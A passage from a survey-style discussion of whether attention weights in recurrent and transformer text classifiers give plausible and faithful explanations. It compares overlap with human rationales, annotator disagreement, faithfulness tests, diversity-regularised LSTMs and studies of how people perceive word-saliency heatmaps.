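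The gap between 0.79 and 0.64 suggests that the large weights fall mainly on the most obvious words and less often on those that only some people would pick. The 0.79 was measured against the words that all three annotators marked, so it does not show that the network matches people better than they match each other. Every annotator has, by definition, marked all of those words. Someone who marked 12 words in a 50-word review, including five that all three annotators marked, would score about 0.92.

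Accuracy does not determine how much a model's attention overlaps with the words people choose. On the shortest reviews, the one-directional network was nearly as accurate as the bidirectional one (0.91 against 0.93), but its AUC was 0.57 to 0.59, not far above chance. Sen and colleagues observe that accuracy and similarity to people both fall as reviews get longer. This holds for the bidirectional network, but the one-directional network lost three points of accuracy while its overlap stayed the same.

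In negative 50-word reviews, it also favoured 2.28 positive words for every negative one, compared with 0.20 for the annotators and 0.19 for the bidirectional network. It still classified 91% of reviews correctly. A likely explanation is that each of its hidden states carries information from earlier words. In "the waiter was rude, the soup was cold, and this used to be a great place", the hidden state for "great" can already include information about the waiter and the soup, so a large weight there may pass on negative information.

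Sen and colleagues conclude that attention in bidirectional networks "can be interpreted as human-like explanations for model predictions". "Human-like" is fair for short reviews. However, they did not alter the weights, so they did not test whether the maps explain the predictions. They also accept, based on the 2019 experiments, that attention is not faithful.

### Pairs of sentences

Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2025) made a similar comparison for natural language inference in *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*. (This is not the Nguyen who ran the guessing experiment.) The preprint dates from January 2025, but they had presented the work at a conference in December 2021, so it belongs with the other studies of recurrent networks from around 2020.

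The human marks come from e-SNLI, a version of the SNLI dataset in which annotators highlighted the words that explain each label. The study used about 3,000 test pairs in which the premise entails the hypothesis. Annotators had highlighted 18% of the words, and nearly three quarters of those were verbs, nouns or adjectives.

The network encodes each sentence with a bidirectional recurrent encoder. To weight the words of one sentence, it takes the dot product of each hidden state with the final vector of the other sentence and applies a softmax. It then merges the weighted sum of hidden states with the sentence's own final vector before classification. Information about both sentences can therefore reach the classifier without passing through the attention weights. In the models of Vashishth and colleagues, information about the hypothesis could reach the classifier only through those weights,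 so altering them severely reduced accuracy. Altering the weights may not have the same effect in this network.

Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot also wrote a simple rule, or heuristic, that produces a map without any trained attention. It scores each word by its similarity to the words of the other sentence:

$$h(w_i) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{v_j \notin S} \mathrm{similarity}(w_i, v_j)\Big)$$

Here *wᵢ* is a word in one sentence, *vⱼ* is a word in the other, *S* is a list of common function words to ignore, similarity is the cosine between word vectors, and σ rescales the scores in a sentence to run from 0 to 1. If the premise is "Two men on bicycles competing in a race" and the hypothesis is "People are riding bikes", then "bicycles" and "bikes" should get high scores.

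The researchers judged that the heuristic matched the human marks well and that attention did not, but they show this comparison only as a plot. The AUCs they report use the heuristic's scores, converted to yes-or-no labels by a threshold, as the reference instead of the human marks.

| Threshold on the heuristic | AUC of human marks | AUC of attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
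| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

From 0.5 upwards, attention was only slightly better than chance at finding the heuristic's words. These figures measure agreement with a formula, so comparing them with the 0.69 to 0.70 agreement with people on restaurant reviews doesn't show that attention is less human-like on pairs of sentences.

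The formula is also a rough substitute for people's choices. Its correlation with the human marks was 0.52 (Pearson's *r*) and 0.44 (Spearman's rank correlation), and the researchers found no dependable relation within individual sentence pairs. Some of this mismatch comes from the instructions. The e-SNLI annotators were told to focus on "non-obvious elements" and skip words that the hypothesis repeats from the premise, but the formula gives identical words the highest possible similarity.

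The evidence that attention did badly here includes both the heuristic and the examples that the researchers inspected, in which the weights were scattered over articles, punctuation and other words that nobody would give as a reason. The scoring function may be partly responsible. It compares each hidden state with a vector that summarises a whole sentence, so it could favour hidden states that contain a summary, such as the one at the final full stop.

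The depth of the encoder also affects how well attention matches human choices. In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) compared networks with one, three and five recurrent layers on e-SNLI, YELP-HAT and HateXplain, a collection of social media posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. Deeper networks classified better, but their attention matched the human marks less closely. With more layers, each hidden state can absorb more information from other words, so the word at its position becomes a poorer guide to what it contains.

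### The annotators disagree too

In the 50-word restaurant reviews, the three annotators each marked 10 to 12 words on average. Together they marked 22 different words, but all three agreed on only five. These averages imply that any two annotators shared about six words, or half of what each had marked.

Sen and colleagues describe several reasons why annotators disagree. Some people mark single words and others whole sentences. "I come here often" sounds like praise to one reader and neutral to another. One lukewarm review received all three possible labels from its three annotators. The person who called it positive marked "go for it", and the person who called it negative marked "otherwise look elsewhere".

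Annotators often disagree more about which words matter when the label itself is a matter of opinion. Muscato and colleagues found an IoU between annotators of 0.35 for one hate-speech dataset and 0.67 for another. Their text mistakenly gives the same dataset name for both numbers, but the lower one almost certainly belongs to HateXplain, the English dataset, because its annotators also agreed less than those of the Portuguese dataset by another statistic. In one HateXplain post, the annotator who chose "offensive" marked the word "idiot", and the two who chose "hate speech" did not.

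For e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues report a kappa of 0.74. This is higher than agreement between independent annotators would be, because they compared each annotator with a majority of three that included the annotator's own vote. In a separate check described in *LiTEx* (2025), two new annotators highlighted 201 items. Their IoU was 0.889 with each other but only 0.659 and 0.712 with the original highlights. The new annotators had been given a written explanation to support, which probably made their task easier.

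People can mark the same words for different reasons. In an example from *LiTEx*, two annotators highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top" to explain the same label. One reasoned that people do not usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Of 1,002 e-SNLI items with at least three explanations each, 613 had explanations of more than one type. An attention map that covered "sweatshirt" and "tank top" would match both annotators' highlights perfectly but could not show which reasoning, if either, the network used.

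A common solution is to take a majority vote. For example, *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) trains attention on the words that at least half of the annotators marked. This produces a single reference map, but it removes minority reasons that may be valid. The choice of reference also affects the score. On short reviews, the same bidirectional network scored 0.79 when a word needed three votes and 0.64 when it needed one.

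### Good cues that nobody marks

People asked for reasons pick words that would persuade another person, but a classifier can use anything that predicts the label. Overlap scores count attention to a word as an error whenever people didn't mark it, even if it helps predict the label.

In YELP-HAT, adjectives made up 24% of the words that people marked and 23% of those with the largest weights in the bidirectional network. Past-tense verbs, however, made up 6% of the network's top words but less than 1% of the human ones. There are two possible explanations, and the overlap score would be the same under both. Unhappy customers may tend to recount what happened ("we waited", "she forgot"), which would make the past tense a real clue to a bad review, although few people would give it as a reason. Alternatively, the hidden states of those verbs may have absorbed sentiment from nearby words.

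SNLI has a better documented example. Words about animals and the outdoors are much more frequent in hypotheses that the premise entails, and a simple model can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot point out that an attention map that accurately showed a network using this shortcut would look implausible to anyone unaware of the shortcut. The map would get a low overlap score even though it revealed something a developer would want to know.

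### Overlap beside effects on the output

None of the four scores measures an effect on the output, because the model's prediction does not appear in any of the formulas. DeYoung and colleagues make this point and report both kinds of measurement for the same models. They ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradients, by LIME and at random. For each ranking, they calculated the AUPRC against human marks and the comprehensiveness, which is the drop in the model's confidence when the top-ranked words are removed, averaged over several cut-offs. The model combined a transformer, a recurrent layer and additive attention.

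| Ranking | Film reviews: AUPRC | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: AUPRC | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.395 | 0.105 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.416 | 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.513 | 0.437 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.357 | 0.081 |

On film reviews, attention agreed best with people, but removing its top words (the comprehensiveness test) changed the model's output less than removing those chosen by gradients or LIME. LIME had the largest effect but agreed with people hardly better than random scores did. On e-SNLI, LIME was best on both measures and attention was only a little better than random on both, so agreement with people and effect on the output do not always conflict.

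In these results, agreement with people and effect on predictions differ most on the articles about clinical trials. Attention had an AUPRC of 0.506 there, against 0.014 for random scores, but its comprehensiveness was −0.002, which is almost no effect. The apparent agreement may be an artefact of how the AUPRC was calculated. If every word has the same weight, the precision-recall curve has only one real point, and a common way of calculating the area draws a straight line from that point to a precision of 1. With 1.4% of words marked, the result is (1 + 0.014)/2 = 0.507. Almost equal attention weights across a very long article could therefore produce the reported score without favouring the marked words.

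## Can attention be made both more convincing and more influential?

Attention can be made both more convincing and more influential, at least in one kind of recurrent network. Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs to make the hidden states of different words less alike. Shuffling the attention weights then changed the predictions more, and people usually preferred the new heatmaps to the old ones. In most other attempts to improve attention, researchers pursued and measured only one of these two goals.

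### Why similar hidden states make the weights nearly irrelevant

Suppose the three hidden states in "plot was terrible" contribute −2, −1.9 and −2.2 to the score for "positive", and the weights are still 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. The probability of "positive" is then 0.107. Swapping the weights of "was" and "terrible" raises it only to 0.124, whereas the same swap raised it from 0.11 to 0.40 when the contributions were −0.5, 0 and −3. With the new contributions, no set of weights can move the probability outside the range from 0.10 to 0.13, because a weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers it averages.

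Mohankumar and colleagues measure how alike the hidden states are by their conicity, which is the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all of them:

$$\mathrm{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(h_i, \bar{h}), \qquad \bar{h} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If conicity is close to 1, the hidden states lie in a narrow cone, and so does every weighted average of them. The classifier then receives a vector that points in nearly the same direction whatever the attention weights are.

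In ordinary LSTMs, average conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across the datasets. For vectors pointing in random directions, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.30. This baseline varies mainly because texts differ in length. If *n* vectors have equal magnitude and are all at right angles to each other, their conicity is 1/√*n*, which is 0.22 for 20 words and 0.02 for 2,000. A conicity of 0.3 is therefore unremarkable for a tweet but high for a hospital record.

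Attention weights can affect the prediction even when conicity is high. Suppose the hidden states are (10, −0.5), (10, 0) and (10, −3), and the classifier uses only the second number in each. Conicity is 0.99, yet swapping the weights of "was" and "terrible" changes the probability from 0.11 to 0.40. This can happen because conicity depends on the whole vector, including parts the classifier may barely use, and the words may differ in the small part it does use. High conicity is therefore a reason to suspect that the weights don't matter, but only a test on the output can confirm it.

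### Two ways to make the hidden states differ

The first remedy, the Orthogonal LSTM, changes the network itself. After computing each hidden state, it subtracts the part that points in the same direction as the mean of the earlier ones:

$$h_t = \hat{h}_t - \frac{\hat{h}_t^\top m_t}{m_t^\top m_t}\, m_t, \qquad m_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} h_i$$

Here *ĥₜ* is the hidden state before the subtraction, and *mₜ* is the sum of the earlier hidden states, which points the same way as their mean. If the earlier states add up to (2, 0) and *ĥₜ* is (0.8, 0.6), the subtraction leaves (0, 0.6).

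The second remedy, the Diversity LSTM, keeps the ordinary network and adds a penalty on conicity to the training objective:

$$L = -\log p(y \mid P, Q) + \lambda\, \mathrm{conicity}(H^P)$$

The first term is small when the network gives the correct label *y* a high probability. (The paper prints the formula without the logarithm but describes this term as a log-likelihood.) *P* is the text whose words receive the attention weights, *Q* is the second text if there is one, and *Hᴾ* contains the hidden states of *P*. The strength of the penalty is λ, which Mohankumar and colleagues set to 0.5 for most datasets, 0.2 for CNN and 0.1 for SNLI.

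Neither remedy requires the hidden state of "terrible" to represent the word "terrible". If a network exchanged the hidden states of "was" and "terrible", the conicity would stay the same, but a heatmap would shade the wrong word. A method called tying addresses this more directly by penalising the distance between each hidden state and the input vector of its own word. Jukić and colleagues used both tying and the conicity penalty to try to reduce disagreement between explanation methods. They chose these two over the Orthogonal LSTM because earlier work had found them more efficient and stable.

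### What changed in the networks

The next table compares the ordinary and Diversity LSTMs with a network that processes each word without its context. QQP contains pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the task is to decide whether the questions in each pair are paraphrases.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Diversity | Accuracy, no context | Conicity, ordinary | Conicity, Diversity |
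|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.8 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| IMDB | 89.5 | 88.5 | 88.3 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Yelp | 95.6 | 95.4 | 92.9 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Diabetes | 92.3 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| SNLI | 78.2 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| QQP | 78.7 | 78.4 | 77.8 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| bAbI, one supporting statement | 99.1 | 100.0 | 42.0 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| CNN | 63.1 | 58.2 | 37.4 | 0.45 | 0.06 |

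The penalty reduced conicity by at least 70% on every dataset and usually lowered accuracy by less than two points. The exception was the CNN dataset, where accuracy fell by about five points. The Orthogonal LSTM lost almost nine points on CNN, but it gained 16 on the bAbI task with two supporting statements.

Mohankumar and colleagues say that both new networks perform significantly better than the one without context. This is clearly true for question answering, but on SST and IMDB the Diversity LSTM does little or no better than the simpler network. For those two datasets, one could get distinct hidden states by dropping the recurrent encoder. On bAbI, however, the Diversity LSTM got a perfect score while the network without context got only 42% right, which shows that the Diversity LSTM's hidden states still carry context. Low conicity therefore doesn't mean that each hidden state contains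 information about only one word.

Shuffling the attention weights changed the outputs of both new networks considerably, while for several datasets it changed the ordinary LSTM's output little. In Serrano and Smith's removal test, the new networks' decisions generally flipped much sooner than the ordinary LSTM's. In paraphrase detection they still flipped late, which the researchers attribute to the need to consider the whole sentence. In question answering the ordinary LSTM already flipped quickly, because it put its weight on the words of the answer and could not give the answer without them.

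Earlier flips are weaker evidence than the shuffling result, because a network that stores less duplicate information may flip its decision sooner in any order of removal. The relevant comparison is between the attention order and a random order within the same network, which the paper shows only in plots.

Another test used machine-generated rationales instead of human ones. For each network, the researchers trained a generator to select a short set of words from which that network could still predict the label. On average, the Diversity LSTM gave these words 54% more attention than the ordinary LSTM did. On IMDB, for example, their share of the attention rose from 0.47 to 0.76, although they made up a smaller part of the text. On Amazon reviews, however, their share of the attention rose only from 0.35 to 0.40 while their share of the text rose from 0.16 to 0.24, so the rationale received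 less attention relative to its length than it did in the ordinary LSTM.

Attention also agreed better with gradients. Pearson's *r* between the two rose from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp and from 0.56 to 0.91 on the easiest bAbI task, though it fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI.

### Less punctuation, and more votes

The ordinary LSTM gave a surprising amount of attention to punctuation, which on Yelp made up 11.0% of the text but received 28.6% of the attention. Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that the hidden states at punctuation marks summarise the context. If so, heavy attention on a full stop could accurately show where the network got its information, even if it looks odd to a reader.

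In the Diversity LSTM, the share of attention on punctuation fell to 3.1% on Yelp. It fell from 23.0% to 3.4% on QQP and from 34.0% to 13.8% on Amazon, where punctuation still received more than its 10.5% share of the text. Adjectives in the four sentiment datasets received 49% more attention on average. Part of that increase is automatic, because the weights must sum to 1, so any attention taken from punctuation goes to other words. On Yelp, spreading that attention over all the other words in proportion to their old weights would have increased each word's weight by 36%.

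The human study compared the heatmaps of the ordinary and Diversity LSTMs on 200 examples from each of four datasets. Three of the researchers' 15 in-house annotators judged each example, and they could skip it if they could not choose. The figures are the percentages of examples on which the majority chose the Diversity LSTM.

| Dataset | Better overall | Highlights all the necessary words | Highlights only important words |
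|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 72.3 | 64.9 | 89.5 |
| SNLI | 62.2 | 67.7 | 61.1 |
| QQP | 88.4 | 88.2 | 92.1 |
| bAbI, one supporting statement | 99.0 | 95.8 | 99.0 |

If the overall figures came from exactly 200 examples, every percentage would be a multiple of 0.5. Three of them aren't, so the paper probably left out examples that annotators skipped. It doesn't report how many it left out or how often the three annotators agreed. The preference is still too strong to be due to chance, even on SNLI.

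But this preference shows only that annotators found the new heatmaps better than the old ones. If the old map shades mostly full stops and the new one shades mostly nouns, annotators may prefer the new one even if it doesn't highlight the right nouns. Punctuation alone might have decided many of the votes. The Yelp results are consistent with this, because the preference for the new maps was by far the strongest on the criterion of highlighting only important words, where shaded punctuation would hurt the old maps most. The researchers could have checked by also showing annotators the old maps with the shading on punctuation removed. If annotators had still preferred the new maps by as much, better word selection would have been the more likely reason.

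Even so, this is unusually good evidence, because the same networks did better both with raters and in tests of how much the weights affect the output. A plausible common cause is that when hidden states are distinct, the network has to put its weight on the informative ones to classify well, and those are more likely to belong to words that a person would pick. But the researchers measured preference and sensitivity separately, so the results do not show whether the maps that people liked best were the ones whose weights most affected the output. The maps also explain the new network, so they don't help someone who wants to understand an LSTM already in use.

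### Similar hidden states or a gate?

Vashishth and colleagues argued that single-sequence models are insensitive to their attention weights because attention in these models is only a gate. Similarity between hidden states is a competing explanation. If it were the main cause, tasks with lower conicity should suffer more from shuffled weights, regardless of how many texts they take as input. The table shows the ordinary LSTM's conicity alongside the accuracy that Vashishth and colleagues' recurrent models lost after shuffling.

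| Dataset | Texts | Conicity | Points of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | one | 0.69 | 5.1 |
| SST | one | 0.68 | 1.7 |
| SNLI | two | 0.56 | 41.0 |
| bAbI, one supporting statement | two | 0.56 | 67.8 |
| Yelp | one | 0.53 | 7.8 |
| bAbI, two | two | 0.48 | 68.3 |
| CNN | two | 0.45 | 54.8 |
| bAbI, three | two | 0.43 | 66.7 |

The number of texts predicts the size of the loss better than conicity does. Yelp lost far less than SNLI and the easiest bAbI task, although its conicity is slightly lower and the similarity account therefore predicts at least as large a loss. The comparison is rough, because the two columns come from different networks. On the two harder bAbI tasks, Mohankumar and colleagues' LSTM answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, while the one that Vashishth and colleagues used answered more than 90% correctly. Still, the difference between one text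 and two is large, and it arises because the second text in these designs can influence the output only through the weights.

The gating argument is much weaker when two models are compared on the same task. The Diversity LSTM computes its attention weights by the same formula as the ordinary LSTM, so its attention is just as much a gate on a film review, yet shuffling the weights changes its output. The formula therefore cannot be what made the weights irrelevant in the ordinary LSTM. Similar hidden states are a better explanation, although the penalty used to reduce that similarity may have changed other things in the network too.

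Neither account explains the diabetes dataset. It has one text per patient and a conicity of 0.61, but Jain and Wallace found that shuffling the attention weights changed their diabetes model's output a lot. Perhaps a few telltale words have hidden states that differ from the rest in the part that the classifier uses, as in the two-number example. Conicity is an average over some 2,000 words, so these few would barely change it.

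### Training attention to please people

Mohankumar and colleagues used no human judgements in training. A more direct way to get convincing attention maps is to train the network with human judgements of which parts of a text are important.

Strout and colleagues trained a network's attention on 1,800 film reviews in which people had marked about eight of 32 sentences as reasons. The network weights each sentence by the predicted probability that a person would mark it. Workers preferred its highlights more than twice as often as those from ordinary attention. For one negative review, ordinary attention gave the most weight to a sentence about characters dealing drugs to raise money, while the network trained on human markings chose a sentence about jokes that fall flat, which is a clearer reason for a negative review.

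The researchers measured that preference but not whether the highlighted sentences influenced the output. Accuracy was 90.0% with human markings, 88.5% with ordinary attention and 86.0% for a network that simply added up the sentence vectors, so the task hardly needs weights. The researchers could have tested influence by removing the three highlighted sentences, then three random ones instead, and comparing the changes in output. The results would have been easy to interpret because these networks encode each sentence separately, without information from its neighbours.

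Nguyen and colleagues, in their 2025 work on the depth of recurrent encoders, also compared three ways of making attention more plausible. Each adds a term for the attention weights to the usual classification loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda L_{\text{attention}}$$

- Regularisation penalises the entropy of the weights, which is high when they are spread evenly, and so pushes the network to concentrate on a few words.
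- Supervision rewards overlap with the words that annotators marked.
- Semi-supervision rewards similarity to a map that a simple rule produces. The rule keeps mainly nouns, verbs and adjectives. For classification it weights them by how often annotators marked them, and for pairs of sentences by their similarity to the words of the other sentence.

With one recurrent layer, regularisation and supervision increased the overlap with human markings on all three datasets. Semi-supervision increased it on restaurant reviews and e-SNLI but had little effect on hate speech, where the same word can be hateful in one post and harmless in another. Semi-supervision also cannot be expected to match human markings much better than its rule does. On restaurant reviews, overlap levelled off at an AUPRC of about 0.65, the same score as the rule's map.

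Too much regularisation made the maps worse. In one example, a strong penalty left the weight on "with" in the premise "Two children re laying on a rug with some wooden bricks" and on "rug" in the hypothesis. The F-score on e-SNLI fell from 0.815 to about 0.793. Supervision also reduced performance on e-SNLI, probably because the dataset's annotators had been told not to mark words that both sentences share, and a network may well need those words. None of the three methods stopped the overlap from falling in deeper networks.

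Nguyen and colleagues measured overlap and classification performance. They did not test whether the weights affected the output or ask anyone to rate the maps. They present plausibility without loss of accuracy as an advantage, which it is for a user who only wants a readable map. But a network that can move its weights to different words without classifying any worse may not depend much on where they are. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries also moved their weights without classifying much worse, but in the opposite direction. Or the supervised network may have learned to use the marked words. Shuffling its weights would help distinguish these possibilities.

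*Learning to Explain* (2026) trains a model called ExpNet to predict, from a transformer's attention patterns, which words people would consider important. It defends agreement with people as the more principled standard for high-stakes uses, because tests that remove words create unfamiliar inputs and a network can compensate for the missing words. Both are real weaknesses of the tests, but agreement with people is still not evidence about the model being explained, and someone like Jacovi and Goldberg's judge would need such evidence.

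### Training attention to matter

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, aimed at faithfulness instead. Their method, task-scaling, gives every word in the vocabulary a learned score that is the same in every context. The network multiplies each hidden state by both its attention weight and this score:

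$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i\, s_{x_i}\, h_i$$

Here *c* is the vector that the classifier receives and $s_{x_i}$ is the score of word $x_i$. In the simplest version, the score is one learned number multiplied by the sum of the entries in the word's input vector. The score is meant to add information about the word itself, because the hidden state also contains information about neighbouring words.

The researchers tested this on five datasets with five encoders. They ranked the words in the text by importance in three ways: by attention weight, by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, and by the product of the two. They then removed words in ranked order and ran the model again. The table gives average results for the simplest version and two of the rankings.

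| Ranking | Attention scoring | Decisions flipped by removing the top word, without → with scaling | Share of words removed before a flip, without → with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | Additive | 8.4% → 7.3% | 0.44 → 0.39 |
| Attention weight | Dot product | 5.4% → 4.3% | 0.60 → 0.52 |
| Weight × gradient | Additive | 11.7% → 14.0% | 0.32 → 0.17 |
| Weight × gradient | Dot product | 8.2% → 11.8% | 0.41 → 0.21 |

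Most of the improvement is in the rankings that use gradients. When words were ranked by attention weight alone, the top word flipped fewer decisions with all three versions of task-scaling than without it. The formula suggests that this is because the attention weights leave out the task-scaling score, which the gradient takes into account. If "terrible" has an attention weight of 0.665, the network multiplies its hidden state by 1.33 when its score is 2 and by 0.07 when its score is 0.1, but a heatmap of the attention weights would look the same in both cases. Task-scaling therefore gives a more faithful explanation mainly to people who use the gradient-based rankings instead of the ordinary heatmap.

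Chrysostomou and Aletras did not ask people to judge the explanations, and they cite Jacovi and Goldberg's view that human evaluation is the wrong way to test faithfulness. That is a good reason not to use ratings to test faithfulness, but it doesn't settle whether people would find the new explanations sensible. Some people probably would not. On hospital records, an average of 220 words had to be removed before the decision flipped. Scaling reduced this to 44, a large improvement but still a long list to read. The scores are also hard to interpret. In tweets about drug reactions, "withdrawal" had a negative score although the researchers considered it relevant to the positive label.

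Some later work on explanations other than attention maps measures both their agreement with human judgements and their effect on predictions. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) scores a classifier's rationales by token F1 and IoU-based F1 against human markings, and by comprehensiveness and sufficiency for faithfulness. It combines these into one overall score by adding the first three and subtracting sufficiency. If a change to the method raised both F1 scores by 0.1 and lowered comprehensiveness by 0.2, the overall score would stay the same, even though the highlighted words would match the human markings more closely and affect the output less.

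## What besides the weights affects how people rate a heatmap?

People rate a word in a heatmap mainly by its colour, but also by its length, the shading of neighbouring words and how many heatmaps they have already seen. Five medical experts also found attention weights more helpful when shown as background shading than as bars. Two sets of ratings can therefore differ even if the weights fit the text equally well.

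### The same colour on different words

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people correctly perceive the word importance that a heatmap displays. They showed crowd workers sentences with each word on a red background, where a stronger red meant the word was more important to the model. Workers then rated how important one of the words was to the model, from 1 ("not important at all") to 7 ("very important"). This should be easier than judging whether a heatmap makes sense, because the colour shows the answer.

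In the main experiment, 50 workers each rated one randomly chosen word in each of 150 short English review sentences, giving 7,500 ratings. The workers were told about a sentiment classifier, but the colours on each sentence were random and different for each worker. Long words were therefore no redder on average than short ones, so the colours could not explain any higher ratings for long words.

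The researchers ran two more experiments. In one, 25 German speakers rated German sentences from a supposed fact-checking model, again with random colours. In the other, 60 English speakers rated review sentences whose colours came from integrated gradients, one of the methods that Neely and colleagues had compared with attention.

To separate the influences on a rating, the researchers fitted an ordinal generalised additive mixed model. It assumes that each rating comes from an underlying score for perceived importance, η, which is a sum of several parts. In simplified form,

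$$\eta = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + \dots + b_p + c_p \cdot \text{colour}$$

Each *f* is a smooth curve that the model estimates from the data, so ratings can rise with word length and then fall. The term *b_p* accounts for participant *p* giving higher or lower ratings than others, and *c_p* accounts for that participant reacting more or less strongly to colour. The full model also has terms for individual sentences and for pairs of factors.

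Estimated cut-off points turn the score η into a rating. In the English experiment with random colours, a score between 1.31 and 3.29 corresponds to a rating of 3, and one between 3.29 and 5.15 to a rating of 4. If the colour alone gives a word a score of 3.0 and its length adds 0.5, the score becomes 3.5 and the rating goes from 3 to 4.

Colour had by far the largest effect, so people did read the heatmap. But several other factors shifted the ratings of equally coloured words:

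- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. On a fixed-width display, the background of "terrible" covers more than twice the area of the background of "was".
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings, perhaps because a longer sentence is more likely to contain a stronger red for comparison.
- Ratings rose over the session. The researchers suggest that people begin cautiously, to leave room for more extreme examples.
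- Words with strong positive or negative sentiment got higher ratings than neutral ones.
- A word got a lower rating when more of the other words in its sentence were redder.

The effect of sentiment suggests that people partly answered a different question, namely which words they would use themselves. Some of the workers' comments support this. One worker gave a red full stop a 3, saying it was unclear why a full stop would be important. Readers of attention maps may likewise discount the heavy weights that recurrent networks sometimes put on punctuation, even where those weights are informative.

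### How a neighbour's shading changes a rating

In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested whether the colours of neighbouring words affect how important a word seems. They used the same question and much the same statistical model, but with 150 Wikipedia sentences and a supposed fact-checking model. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw colours from SHAP, another method for scoring the importance of words.

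In the sentence "The company has been headquartered in New York since its IPO", "York" belongs to the same phrase as its left neighbour, "New", but not its right neighbour, "since". The researchers counted two neighbouring words as a phrase if they formed a small grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often in Wikipedia. They then estimated how a word's rating changed with the difference in colour between it and each neighbour.

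They found two opposite effects when the colours were random. When a moderately coloured word formed a phrase with the word to its left, its rating moved towards that neighbour's colour, which psychologists call assimilation. For example, a strong red on "New" would make "York" seem more important. When a neighbour on either side was not part of the phrase, the rating moved away from that neighbour's colour, which psychologists call contrast. A strong red on "since" would make "York" seem less important.

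One possible explanation is that people see a phrase as a unit and spread its colour across its words, but compare the colours of words that do not belong together. But the evidence for the exact pattern is weak. Of the three neighbour effects that were significant with random colours, two had *p*-values of 0.038 and 0.049. With SHAP colours, only the right neighbour within a phrase had a significant effect, and it could produce assimilation or contrast, depending on how strongly coloured the rated word was. It is therefore reasonable to expect a word's neighbours to affect its rating, but not to predict in which direction.

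The follow-up also repeated the earlier tests. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect in each experiment. The first three columns come from Schuff and colleagues and cover only ordinary heatmaps, and the last two come from Jacovi and colleagues.

| Factor | English reviews, random | German, random | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
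|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Position in the session | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Colour rank within the sentence | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Capitalisation | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no | no | no |
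| Sentiment | yes | not tested | no | not reported | not reported |

Word length is the only factor that affected ratings in every experiment, and position in the session was the next most consistent. The text of the follow-up says that the effect of capitalisation was reproduced with SHAP colours, but its results give a *p*-value of 0.71. A factor that had an effect in only one of the five experiments could easily be a chance finding, since the researchers tested many factors at once.

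### Do these results apply to attention?

None of the five experiments used attention weights, but the results are relevant to attention maps because viewers see the coloured words and not the calculation behind them.

The effects may differ in size for attention weights, though. Random scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the sentences had many intermediate colours, while attention weights often concentrate on a few words and leave the rest almost white. The effects of neighbouring words and colour rank depend on how the colours are distributed over the sentence, and they did differ between random and SHAP scores. The texts were also single sentences, far shorter than IMDB reviews. People rated single words rather than whole maps, so it is an inference, though a natural one, that someone who misreads the importance of words will also judge the map differently.

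Researchers must also choose how to convert weights into colours. Jacovi and colleagues divided all their SHAP scores by 0.405, the largest in their data, so that the colours would use the full range. Suppose a nearly flat attention map gives "plot", "was" and "terrible" weights of 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35. Dividing by the largest weight gives 0.94, 0.91 and 1, so the three words look almost equally red. If the researcher rescales the weights so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1, the values become 0.33, 0 and 1, and "terrible" stands out. A rater might call the second picture convincing and the first useless, although the weights are the same.

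### Correcting the colours, or replacing them

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies. One adjusts the colours to cancel the distortion that the statistical model predicts. For each word, the researchers calculated

$$\text{bias} = u(s, x) - u(s, x_{\text{ref}})$$

where *u* is the perceived importance that the model predicts, *s* is the word's score, *x* describes the word and its sentence, and *x*_ref describes a neutral reference case. If the bias is positive, people are likely to overrate the word, and the procedure makes its colour paler. If it is negative, the procedure makes the colour stronger. Because changing one colour alters the ranks of the other words, the procedure goes through the sentence repeatedly. In one example, it made "thanks" paler and strengthened the other words, including the dots at the end.

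The second remedy put a vertical bar for each word in a separate area. All the bars had the same width and a fixed top and bottom, so a long word no longer received more colour than a short one.

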